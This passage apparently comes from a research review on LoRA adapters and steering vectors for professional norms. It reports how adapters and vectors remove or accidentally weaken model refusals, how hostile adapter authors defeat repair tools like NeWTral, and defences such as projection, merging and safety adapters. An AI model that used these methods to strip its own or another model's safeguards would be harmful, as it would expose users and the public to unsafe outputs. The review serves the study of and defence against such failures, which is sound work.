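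The results were worse for a version of Qwen that reads images as well as text. An adapter for illegal activity reduced refusals of requests about physical harm from 100% to 62.0%. With an adapter for fraud, the model still refused 48.1% of the fraud requests that the adapter was meant to allow. Tan and colleagues suspect that the image data diluted the effect of changing a single block, and that their categories overlapped too much.

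### Adding adapters together

A professional may need permission in several fields. Ten fields give 1,023 possible combinations, too many to train an adapter for each. PALETTE needs only ten adapters, because the provider can add together the updates that a user needs:

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …

For an input x that lies outside all the allowed fields, the sum moves the output of this matrix by at most

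‖B₁A₁x‖ + ‖B₂A₂x‖ + …

Training pushes each of these terms towards zero on such inputs, so the total should stay small. Tan and colleagues say that the bound covers only one matrix and one fixed input, and doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse.

Their own figures show why the caution is needed. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rates in three categories that neither adapter was meant to affect.

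| Adapters loaded | Violence | Hate | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disinformation | 95.2% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Sexual content | 95.2% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 73.5% | 68.9% | 70.4% |

If the losses were additive, the bottom row would be 90.4%, 82.1% and 85.1%. The actual figures are 13 to 17 points lower, likely because refusal works roughly like a threshold. In the toy model from the previous section, a harmful request had a refusal score of 4. An adapter that lowers the score by 2.5 leaves the refusal in place, but two such adapters together lower it to −1, and the model no longer refuses.

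Not every pair behaved this way. With the hate and disinformation adapters combined, refusals stayed at 95.2% for violence, 92.6% for sexual content and 88.9% for illegal activity, close to the rates with the disinformation adapter alone. So a provider can't tell which combinations are safe by testing adapters one at a time. It has to test the combinations themselves, which brings back some of the work that adding adapters was meant to avoid.

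### Roles with written rules

CoSApien, a test set that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closer to professional norms because each scenario has its own written rules. In one scenario, a game developer's policy permits threats, cursing and bloody battle scenes but not severed limbs. Characters may insult an enemy nation if the plot involves a war, but they may not insult a religion. The model should therefore write a scene in which mercenaries curse a rival country before an ambush but decline to write a duel in which one fighter mocks the other's faith, although a general rule about hateful content would treat both requests alike.

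Tan and colleagues tried three of these roles on Llama 2 7B. For the game developer, the share of allowed requests that the model answered rose from 46.0% to 88.0%, while correct refusals of disallowed requests fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.8%. For a public prosecutor, answers to allowed requests rose from 66.7% to 88.2%, and the model still refused every disallowed one. With conditional steering, the model answered almost as many allowed requests, but correct refusals fell to 22.9% for the developer and 47.9% for the prosecutor.

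The remaining role, an Arab publisher, needed a stricter model than the base. Its rules exclude topics such as pork and alcohol that are harmless elsewhere, and the base model correctly declined only 34.5% of the disallowed requests. The adapter raised that to 86.2% without making the model decline more of the allowed ones. This matters for an exchangeable layer because a profession's norms often forbid things that ordinary users may do, as a lawyer's duty to a former client does.

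These figures rest on little data. The original set had so few items for the three roles that Tan and colleagues had a language model write more, then checked them by hand, bringing the total to 300. The full benchmark is small as well. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a model that scores answers according to the safety rules it is given. Its training data includes 260,000 examples made by varying the safety categories attached to existing conversations, but the paper's version of CoSApien has only 200 test items. With 200 items, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

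CoSApien also measures only which requests the model answers, not how it does the work. A reply to the prosecutor could therefore count as correct even if it ignored evidence that favoured the defendant.

### Generating an adapter from a list of policies

PALETTE requires a trained adapter for each field. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It receives a list of safety policies, each marked on or off, and produces a LoRA that makes the model follow the policies that are on. A frozen text model first turns each policy into a list of numbers. Attention layers combine these lists, masking out any policy that is off, and a generator converts the result into the LoRA's matrices A and B. Every layer of the language model gets the same matrices.

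Pathmanathan and Huang used the language model itself to generate the training examples. They recorded its answers to a harmful request with every policy in the prompt, with all but the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. The hypernetwork then learned to produce adapters that made the model give the answer matching the switches, without any policies in the prompt. A later training stage rewarded the matching answer over the mismatched one.

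With all policies turned on, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model responded safely to 97.6% of the test requests, according to a guard model. It responded safely to 80.0% without an adapter and 93.6% with the policies written into its prompt. A model trained separately on the full set of policies reached 97.0%. The hypernetwork's advantage is that it covers every subset of the policies, while separate training needs a new model for each.

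Switching policies off had less predictable effects. For some categories, including violence, the answers stayed safe even though the model's written reasoning referred less to the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the base model, which had already learned to refuse such requests. The base model therefore appears to limit the swappable component by enforcing a rule that the component has dropped.

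However, the result provides little evidence about how strong that constraint is. When a policy was off, the training target was the language model's own answer without that policy, so if the base model refused, the hypernetwork learned to produce an adapter that refused too. PALETTE's training, by contrast, aimed to remove the refusal and succeeded. The persistence shows that a base model's refusals can survive an adapter that wasn't trained to remove them.

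The base model may not fully explain the caution either. In an earlier stage of the same study, with the relevant policy switched off, the adapted model responded safely to 90.9% of requests, compared with 80.0% for the unadapted model. Some of the caution must have come from the adapter, perhaps because policies that were still on also covered the request, or because the training had made the model more careful in general.

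Pathmanathan and Huang also tested pairs of switches that they had left out of the training data. With misinformation and privacy both off, references to them in the 7-billion-weight model's reasoning fell by 77% and 52%, while references to the sexual-content policy, which was still on, changed by only 3%. With privacy and sexual content off, references to misinformation changed by 34%, even though that policy was still on. All the policies concern categories of harm, such as harassment and self-harm. A hospital could presumably write its confidentiality rules as another policy, but Pathmanathan and Huang didn't test whether the generator would handle that kind of policy.

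### What steering vectors can carry

A steering set would be an attractive way to store professional norms, since an operator could switch each norm on or off and adjust its strength. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested the limits of this flexibility in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built 36 vectors for writing traits, such as a formal tone, rhyme and screenplay style, and tried them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These traits are stylistic rather than professional norms, but the tests show what happens when someone relies on many vectors at once.

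Steering worked well for some traits and hardly at all for others. A formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the most reliable in both models, while rhyme, screenplay form and a third-person perspective were among the least. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best when a trait affects the whole text and models already tend to show it. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, and a vector added at every position cannot target only those positions.

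The strength of the vectors also depended on the task. Subbiah and colleagues made them from short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then used them for summaries and emails. Many became much weaker, especially in summaries, though the tweet style became stronger. An operator who tuned a vector for bedside manner on general health questions could therefore get a different effect when the model summarises a patient's notes.

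Subbiah and colleagues got worse results from combining two vectors than from using each alone. They scored how strongly each trait appeared and how coherent the text was from 0 to 100, and treated text with a coherence score below 75 as at least partly incoherent. One method removes from the second vector the part that lies along the first, so that the two are perpendicular. On Llama, this lost 15.7 points of trait strength compared with using each vector alone, and coherence fell to 56.0. These results don't test only perpendicular vectors, because the method left the vectors unchanged when they worked best at different layers. Another method scales the vectors to the same length and averages them. At the better of two layers, it kept coherence at 87.6 but lost 22.7 points of trait strength.

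By the time four vectors were active, most methods gave no trait expression on the summaries and emails, or a negative score. Part of the reason for the averaging method is arithmetic. The activations change by

α × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4,

where each v has length 1 and α is the overall strength. If α stays the same, each trait gets a quarter of the push it would have had alone. Raising α might restore the traits, but Subbiah and colleagues point out that this means retuning whenever the number of traits changes. They had to stop tuning somewhere, so better settings may exist.

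In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why some vectors fail. Braun tested one model, Llama 2 7B, on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, which are closer to norms than writing style is. Even when steering works on average, it can have no effect on some questions or push the answer the wrong way.

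A steering vector is the average of the differences between paired training examples, and it was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. If two differences of length 1 are parallel, their average also has length 1 and fits both. If they are at right angles, the average has length 0.71 and lies 45 degrees from each, and if they are opposite, they cancel out. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector.

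Braun also made vectors from seven styles of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the examples is therefore unlikely to make such a behaviour easier to steer. Braun concludes that the method is the problem, because a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

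Many professional norms are probably conditional in this way. A doctor must usually keep a patient's information confidential, but in some cases a duty to warn takes priority. A vector that pushes the model towards silence would help in the usual cases and do harm in the exceptions, and examples of both would partly cancel in the average. Neither Braun nor Subbiah and colleagues tested a conditional norm like this one, so this prediction is a guess based on how the method works. An adapter is more flexible because its correction BAx depends on the input, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same amount every time.

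### Adapters, steering and instructions compared

Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as more specific than LoRA or prompting, meaning that it has fewer unintended effects on other behaviour. They base these ratings on earlier studies and call them indicative. In the PALETTE results, however, the trained adapters affected other fields far less than conditional steering did. The two are compatible if precision depends mostly on how an add-on is trained and less on its type. PALETTE's adapters were trained with explicit examples of what to leave unchanged.

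An ordinary LoRA can affect fields far from its training data. In *When to Adapt* (2026), a LoRA trained on news articles lowered a model's average accuracy on twelve legal tasks from 71.91% to 44.67%. This is a loss of skill, not of norms, but it shows how much a narrow adapter can alter in an unrelated field. Much of the damage depended on the learning rate. Accuracy on the legal tasks was 68.54% at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 61.08% at 10⁻⁵.

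There is less direct evidence about the precision of instructions. Tan and colleagues tested a prompt-based method, AutoDAN, which barely reduced refusals on Llama 3.1 8B and lowered the model's general scores from 69.8% to about 44%. But AutoDAN is an automated attack, and a plain instruction that sets out a professional's role and duties might do better or worse.

Instructions need no training, but the model has to read them with every request. In Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison, putting all the policies in the prompt used an average of 2,082 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per request, compared with 577 for a generated adapter. Training a PALETTE adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, including the search for a direction, took about four and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card. Steering needs no training, but for each trait, Subbiah and colleagues generated about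 5,000 sample responses and then searched for a layer and a strength. A profession with dozens of norms would multiply that work.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of methods for combining several behaviours. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to satisfy two or three requirements at once, such as answering in Spanish, in lower case and within 50 words. A computer can check these, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement. With two requirements, the model met both 90.7% of the time when given written instructions, 81.5% with merged LoRAs and 1.6% with ordinary steering vectors. With three, the figures were 83.7%, 58.4% and 0.6%.

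Radevski and colleagues also tested their own add-on, the steering token, a trained vector that is placed in the prompt like an extra word and represents one behaviour. Another trained token serves as "and". Steering tokens did about as well as written instructions on combinations of familiar behaviours. When at least one behaviour had not been used to train the "and" token, they met three requirements 59.5% of the time, against 54.0% for instructions and 62.9% for both together. The merged LoRAs scored only 17.6% on those combinations.

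Steering failed almost completely here, partly because one fixed direction is a poor tool for hitting a word count. The LoRA result is more informative. Each adapter had learned its own behaviour without any training to stay neutral elsewhere, unlike PALETTE's adapters, and merging them reduced performance far more than combining instructions did. A hospital that wanted a model to be frank with clinicians, discreet about patients and cautious about dosages might do better to put the last two in written instructions than to merge three adapters. However, norms could prove harder to combine by any of these methods than requirements about language and length, which have no exceptions and rarely conflict in substance.

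### Medicine, law and fiction

None of these experiments trained an adapter on a profession's written code and then checked whether the model followed it. The adapters named after professions are mostly meant to teach knowledge or format.

In medicine, *Adaptive Minds* reports that a medical adapter answered 75.0% of 500 medical exam questions correctly. A finance adapter for the same model got 75.4%, so the medical training brought no visible advantage even in medical knowledge. The exam doesn't test whether the model respects a patient's wishes or admits that it isn't sure. The mental-health benchmark from Shen and colleagues, described earlier, does measure ethical conduct, and a medical model did badly on it. But the general model that outperformed the medical one was larger and from a different family, so the gap can't be attributed to medical training alone.

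*Adaptive Minds* reports that the base model scored 0% on a task that involves labelling legal text, while the legal adapter scored 84%. The paper describes this gain as one of format. The base model had often produced sensible labels in the wrong form, such as a short code where the scoring program expected a number, and the adapter learned the expected form. The result doesn't show whether the model would keep a client's secret or notice a conflict of interest.

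A better test for either profession would load an adapter trained on its professional code into a base model, then compare the model's responses with and without the adapter to requests like those Anichkov and colleagues drew from Russian codes. It would also include requests that test other professions' norms, to measure spillover, and requests that violate universal prohibitions, to check whether the fixed layer still enforced them. CoSApien has this structure on a small scale, with written rules, requests they allow and requests they forbid.

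For fiction, the best evidence concerns models without adapters. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains. The portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly. Models had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and tended to replace their scheming with open aggression.

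This is a failure by a novelist's standards, even though the model refused nothing. It also suggests that a base model's safety training already limits the abilities a fiction adapter can draw on, even where no universal rule requires it, since a story about a liar deceives nobody. The game-developer adapter shows that an adapter can change such limits, at least for violence and insults. Deceit is harder because the adapter would have to make the characters better liars without making the model less honest with the writer, and no experiment described here has tried to do one without the other.

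## Experiments on refusals lost by accident

Most people who train a medical or legal adapter don't intend to change the base model's refusals. They train on examples of good work in the field and check whether the model has improved at the job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even this kind of harmless training could weaken the refusals of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than training on harmful examples did. In later experiments, the loss varied a great deal, and sometimes there was none.

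### What harmless training does to refusals

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five safety-trained models on four ordinary tasks each, such as sorting news stories by topic and answering yes-or-no questions. The average attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. The rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 41.0% to 60.0% after training on news topics, while the rate for Llama 3 8B fell slightly, from 36.7% to 34.1%, after training on yes-or-no questions.

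These levels depend heavily on the judge. For the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge rated 42.9% of the answers as harmful. A second judge looked at a sample of 2,400 answers and rated only 80 (3.3%) as harmful. Both judges found that fine-tuning had made the model less safe.

Results also conflict among studies of LoRA alone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 82% to 95%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though harmful training did more damage.

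*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests one reason for the disagreement. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on several sets of 100 harmless examples, using the same LoRA settings each time. Ordinary examples barely changed the harm score of the model's answers (1.01 before training and 1.00 after). The researchers then used harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. The more of these requests the model refused before training, the more harmful its answers became afterwards. The score reached 1.07 with a set it had refused 6% of the time, and 2.03 with a set it had refused 88% of the time. These examples pair such requests with helpful answers, so they train the model not to refuse even though their content is harmless. The pattern is clear, but each score comes from a single training run.

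Professional data probably contains more of these requests than general data. For example, a toxicologist might ask about lethal doses, and a defence lawyer might ask how a burglar got past an alarm. A base model may refuse both questions, but a good training example would answer them. Training an adapter on carefully prepared medical data could therefore weaken refusals more than training one on carelessly prepared school maths data.

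Other explanations concern the model more than the data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the loss of refusals to brittle safety training or to the original model's resistance to that training. These explanations could all be true, since training that works against refusals would remove them more easily if they were brittle.

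### Evidence from image models

Image generators provide some evidence that LoRA does less damage to safeguards than wider retraining. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested eleven methods for stopping Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing unsafe images, such as nudity and violence. They applied each method, then trained the model further on harmless captioned photographs, either with LoRA or by retraining all the weights. Six methods held up better under LoRA, one held up equally well either way, and four held up worse under LoRA.

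Some of the differences were large. On a robustness score where higher is safer, a method called STEREO scored 0.383 after full retraining and 0.923 after LoRA. Two of the weakest methods scored below 0.2 either way, so using LoRA did little to preserve safety training that was already fragile.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, because the LoRA runs made one to three passes through the data and the full retraining made 10 to 20. Fewer passes without LoRA might have protected the models just as well. The methods also suppress visual concepts rather than teach the model to decline requests, so the result may not carry over to language models.

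### Adapters that never learned to refuse

*You Snooze, You Lose* reports a much larger gap. The researchers trained adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law, finance and chemistry, on seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They also trained a second version of each adapter on the same domain data with safety examples mixed in. Averaged over the seven models, the attack success rate was 69.8% with the domain adapters and 1.4% with the second versions.

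All seven base models were raw versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or decline harmful requests. They therefore had no refusals for domain training to destroy. The researchers chose them so that any refusals that appeared after a repair must have come from the repair. The gap shows how much safety data adds to an adapter when the base model contributes nothing, but it isn't evidence about how well a base-model constraint survives.

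One comparison in the paper tested domain adapters on base models with instruction training. The average attack success rate was 54.1%, compared with 71.4% for adapters on raw base models. Instruction training seems to have helped, but the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include the same models without adapters, so we can't tell how much of the 54.1% the adapters caused. The study's standard recipe also allowed up to 500 passes through the training data, and lighter training might have left more refusals in place.

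A hospital that loads a medical adapter onto a raw model gets an unsafe system, but the remedy depends on why the system lacks refusals. If the raw model never had them, the hospital could switch to a base model with safety training. If the adapter removed them, the hospital would have to change or repair the adapter.

### Repairing a finished adapter

The paper's repair tool, NeWTral, is for someone who has downloaded a finished adapter and has neither its training data nor any safety data. NeWTral is a group of neural networks that take in the adapter's matrices A and B and output replacements for them. The researchers trained the networks on pairs of adapters to turn each matrix of a domain adapter into something close to the matching matrix of its safety-trained counterpart. Matrices of different shapes go to different networks.

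Two translators do this job differently. The cautious one makes small changes and preserves most of the adapter's expertise, but leaves more harmful answers. The aggressive one usually makes the adapter safer, but pushes all adapters towards nearly the same weights. The researchers measured this with the cosine between updates from different fields, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average was 0.03 for the original adapters and 0.09 for the safety-trained twins, but 0.91 after the aggressive translation. A medical adapter repaired this way lost its clinical tone and answered like a general assistant.

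NeWTral therefore blends the two. For each matrix it computes

repaired matrix = (1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version,

where g lies between 0 and 1. A small network called a router chooses g from simple statistics of the matrix, such as its mean and variance. It never sees the safe twin, but its choices closely tracked how much correction each matrix needed, with a correlation of 0.85.

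The paper's results suggest that applying a single correction to every adapter, though simpler, would fail. For eight fields on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers calculated the weight change that separates each domain adapter from its safe twin. The changes for different fields were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028. The weight change that makes a medical adapter safe is therefore nearly unrelated to the one that makes a legal adapter safe.

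On adapters that the translators had not seen in training, NeWTral cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. The repaired adapters kept about 88% of their similarity to the original experts' answers, and their accuracy on questions in their own field fell by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the safety-trained twins. The repair also worked on unfamiliar fields. Leaving a field out of the translators' training raised the attack success rate on that field's adapters by only 0.7 to 6.7 points, according to one of the judges. An automated attack that keeps rewording harmful requests was harder to stop and succeeded 27.9% of the time, down from 71.8% before the repair.

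The results were weaker on adapters from outside the laboratory. The researchers tested the repair on 14 adapters from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the share of coherent, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, while two became worse by 4 and 6 points. Of 1,000 answers to harmful prompts, 207 changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful, so an operator can't assume that the repair will preserve every existing refusal.

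The person using NeWTral needs only the adapter, but someone else must first train the translators, using safety data and many pairs of adapters. Each base model needs its own set, so a chat model with safety training would need translators trained on adapters for that model. The translators also require adapters of rank 32, so the researchers had to convert those of other ranks. For Qwen2.5-7B, repairing an adapter took 565 seconds, about half as long as training one with a safety term included.

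### Merging and reusable safety adapters

Instead of repairing the adapter, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, add safety by arithmetic. Their method, MergeAlign, uses three models of the same shape: a raw model with weights W₀, a domain expert trained from it with weights W_d, and a general assistant with safety training, also made from it, with weights W_s. The merged weights are

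W₀ + (W_d − W₀) + (W_s − W₀).

The first and last terms add up to W_s, so the result is the safety-trained model plus the change that turned the raw model into an expert. The equivalent for adapters would be to train a domain adapter on a raw model and then load it onto the safety-trained version.

This worked well for Llama 3 8B in medicine and finance. The merged models were about as safe as the general assistant and lost little of their expertise. For comparison, Thakkar and colleagues trained the experts directly on safety preferences, which made the medical expert about 15% safer but the financial one no safer. Merging also made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a maths model less safe and worse at maths.

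MergeAlign may have an advantage because its domain training starts from the raw model, which has no refusals for the domain data to train against. If the explanation in *Safety Offset Learning* is right, a change learned from the raw model might damage refusals less when added to a safety-trained model. This is a guess, and the failure in maths shows that such changes can still interfere. The experts were also full models, so the result may not hold for LoRA adapters.

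SafeGene puts the safety correction in a separate adapter that works with any fine-tuned model of the same architecture. To make the adapter, the researchers weaken the refusals of a copy of a safe model, then train LoRA updates that bring the copy's behaviour back towards the original's. They keep the updates only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. For each fine-tuned model, they adjust only one number per layer, which sets how strongly the update applies.

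This lowered the average attack success rate across the five models described above from 39.9% after fine-tuning to 28.4%, below their original 32.2%. Average accuracy on the four tasks stayed at 90.1%. Since all five models had safety training, this is better evidence than NeWTral's about restoring refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. The method needs some safety examples for each task model, and the paper advises developers to check that the added safety doesn't cause too many needless refusals.

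The universal rules could also be stored in a reusable safety adapter that the operator always loads alongside a swappable medical or legal one. But these rules would hold only while the operator kept the safety adapter loaded. It would also have to work in combination with the other adapters, and the tests of paired adapters in the previous section showed that a pair's effect on refusal isn't always the sum of the separate effects.

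### Steering vectors with no link to safety

The audits of steering took safety-trained models and compared each one with and without a vector, so they measured refusals that the vector removed. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of which directly concerns refusal, and measured how the models responded to 100 harmful requests.

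Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests without steering and 42% with the self-awareness vector. The figure rose to 80% when the researchers also reworded the requests with a simple attack. The 42% is an extreme case, because most vectors changed the rate by less than 15 points without attack wording. The average change for this model, up or down, was 3.3 points across all vectors and strengths. Some vectors made models safer, including one for coordinating with other AI systems.

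Li and colleagues explain these differences by geometry, since a steering vector for another trait can point partly along the model's refusal direction or partly against it. Suppose someone adds a steering vector of length 10 to the toy model above, where a harmful request has a refusal score of 4. A cosine of −0.3 between the vector and the refusal direction lowers the score by 3, and the model still refuses. A cosine of −0.5 lowers the score by 5, to below zero, and the model answers.

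The audit supports this explanation for all but the smallest model. Under one type of attack wording, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the attack success rate in the larger models, but 2% in the smallest, which has 3 billion weights. The same overlap also affected how three Qwen models responded to harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced needless refusals, while a vector pointing towards refusal sharply increased them.

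If overlap were the whole explanation, removing it should solve the problem. Li and colleagues did this by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along the refusal direction:

v − (v · r)r,

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. This reduced the average change in attack success rate by only about 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate part of what the subtraction removed.

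Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by learning which direction to remove. For each vector, they searched for a direction whose removal would restore the unsteered model's refusals while keeping the steering effect and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test, most of which used attack wording.

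| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned removal made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. It also mostly kept the intended effect: the 14-billion-weight model retained 88% of it on average, and the other two models showed a slightly stronger effect than before. Needless refusals on a set of borderline requests rose by at most about four points. The restrictions on the search were necessary, because needless refusals rose by 50 points in one test without them.

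So most of the harm these vectors did to safety could be separated from their intended effect. But an operator has to find the harmful part of each vector using harmful test requests, and the main experiments covered only three traits. The harmful part might be harder to separate in a vector for bedside manner or legal caution if the norm concerns when to answer and when to hold back.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a developer might want. One, meant to stop needless refusals, lowered Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the model's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% without any attack wording. This isn't surprising, since they made the vector by reversing a refusal direction. The effect was more accidental with a vector that encourages answers in JSON, a standard data format. It raised Llama 2 7B's share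 of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%.

Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few words of an answer. A refusal usually begins with an apology, but a JSON answer begins with a bracket, and once the model has written the bracket, it tends to continue with the requested content. A hospital that steers a model to fill in structured patient records could therefore weaken its refusals without changing any setting that appears related to safety.

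### Careless authors and hostile ones

In nearly all these experiments, the person who made the adapter was not trying to remove refusals, so the results are useful for judging the risk from careless authors. They can show how often ordinary training weakens refusals, which kinds of data make this more likely, and whether a repair helps. An operator can also test for weakened refusals fairly easily by running the same harmful requests with and without the adapter.

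A hostile author chooses the training data, so the average result of ordinary training doesn't show how much harm that person could do. Harmless LoRA training raised one Llama model's refusal rate to 95%. But when explicitly harmful examples made up 5% of the training data, LoRA produced attack success rates of 94% to 96% in the same model and a Qwen model, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Projection during training lowered the rates only to between 84% and 88%.

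The steering audits have a similar limit. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the developer chooses the vector and the attacker can only send requests. An attacker who supplied the vector could aim it directly against refusal instead of relying on an accidental overlap. Li and Kasneci's learned correction held up against kinds of attack wording absent from its training, but they didn't test it on vectors designed to survive it.

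The NeWTral researchers tested an attack in which a hostile publisher has a copy of the translators and prepares an adapter to defeat them. After the repair, the model answered 85.0% of harmful questions with the prepared adapter, compared with 2.5% with the same adapter before this preparation. With no repair, the figure was 82.5%, so the attack cancelled the repair's entire benefit.

The attack did leave a trace, which the researchers found by comparing the direction in which the publisher had moved the adapter's weights with the direction of NeWTral's correction. The average cosine was −0.78 for prepared adapters and +0.53 for adapters retrained with safety data. The researchers didn't turn this into a detector, and the comparison requires a copy of the adapter from before the attack, which someone downloading it would not normally have.

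## Tests of limits placed on the adapter's update

Projection is the most literal way to build a fixed layer. The owner of the base model marks some directions as protected, and the software removes the part of any update that lies along them. This can guarantee that one specific thing stays the same whatever the adapter contains.

### How projection works

Suppose the protected directions each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix U. For any list of numbers z, UUᵀz is the part of z that lies along the protected directions, so (I − UUᵀ)z is what remains without it. Applying this to an adapter's output gives the update

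(I − UUᵀ)BA.

Since UᵀU = I, the new update has nothing left along the protected directions:

Uᵀ(I − UUᵀ)BA = (Uᵀ − Uᵀ)BA = 0.

For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers and U protects the first axis. Then UUᵀ keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, and I − UUᵀ does the reverse. If an adapter would change the output by (3, 2), applying I − UUᵀ reduces that change to (0, 2), so a base output of (4, 1) becomes (4, 3) instead of (7, 3).

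In the toy model of refusal above, the rank-one update that erased the refusal score had B = −u. If u is a protected direction, the projection reduces this update to zero. The protection also holds when an operator loads several adapters together, because a sum of updates with no component along U also has no component along U. A limit on the size of each update does not guarantee the same limit on their sum.

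However, the guarantee covers only one layer, for a fixed input x. An adapter in an earlier layer can change x and therefore Wx. A later layer may also depend on more than the protected number. If it subtracts the second number from the first to get a refusal score, the base output (4, 1) scores 3, but a permitted change of (0, 4) lowers the score to −1. Protecting every direction in every layer would prevent this but leave the adapter unable to do anything. The method therefore depends on finding a small set of directions that affect safety and little else.

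### Finding directions in weights and outputs

An early method, Safe LoRA, finds its directions by comparing two sets of weights. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtracted the weights of a raw model from those of the chat model made from it:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

Hsu and colleagues treated V as a record of what safety training had changed, and assumed that updates do harm when they depart from it. Safe LoRA therefore keeps the part of an update that lies along V's directions and removes the rest. This is the opposite of the projection derived above. If V lay along the first axis, (3, 2) would become (3, 0). The method is applied after training, and only to layers where the original and projected updates differ by more than a set amount. Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation that also rescales the part it keeps.

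The Safe LoRA paper tested its method on Llama 2 7B after training the model on 100 purely harmful examples. The training raised the attack success rate to 95.8%, and Safe LoRA brought it back down to 3.0%, the same as before training. But an adapter trained only on harmful data has no useful skill to preserve, so an operator could delete it instead.

A harder test mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarising conversations. Safe LoRA cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data, left the attack success rate slightly higher, at 10.3%. On Llama 3 8B, SafeInstr did better, with a rate of 8.5% compared with 10.3% for Safe LoRA.

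Li, Si and colleagues (2025) use the projection derived above in *SaLoRA*. They ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the base model, recorded each layer's outputs, and took the 32 strongest directions in those outputs as U. The projection stays in place during training, so the adapter has to learn its task without the protected directions. Afterwards, the software multiplies B by I − UUᵀ and saves the result as ordinary adapter matrices. However, the method also has to store the adapter's starting values, which doubles the file size.

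The researchers trained four models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no deliberately harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer, using adapters of rank 16.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
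| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA didn't make the adapters less capable. In a separate test on commonsense reasoning, Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA's higher score depended on starting the adapter from values fitted to the task, because with ordinary starting values it did worse than LoRA.

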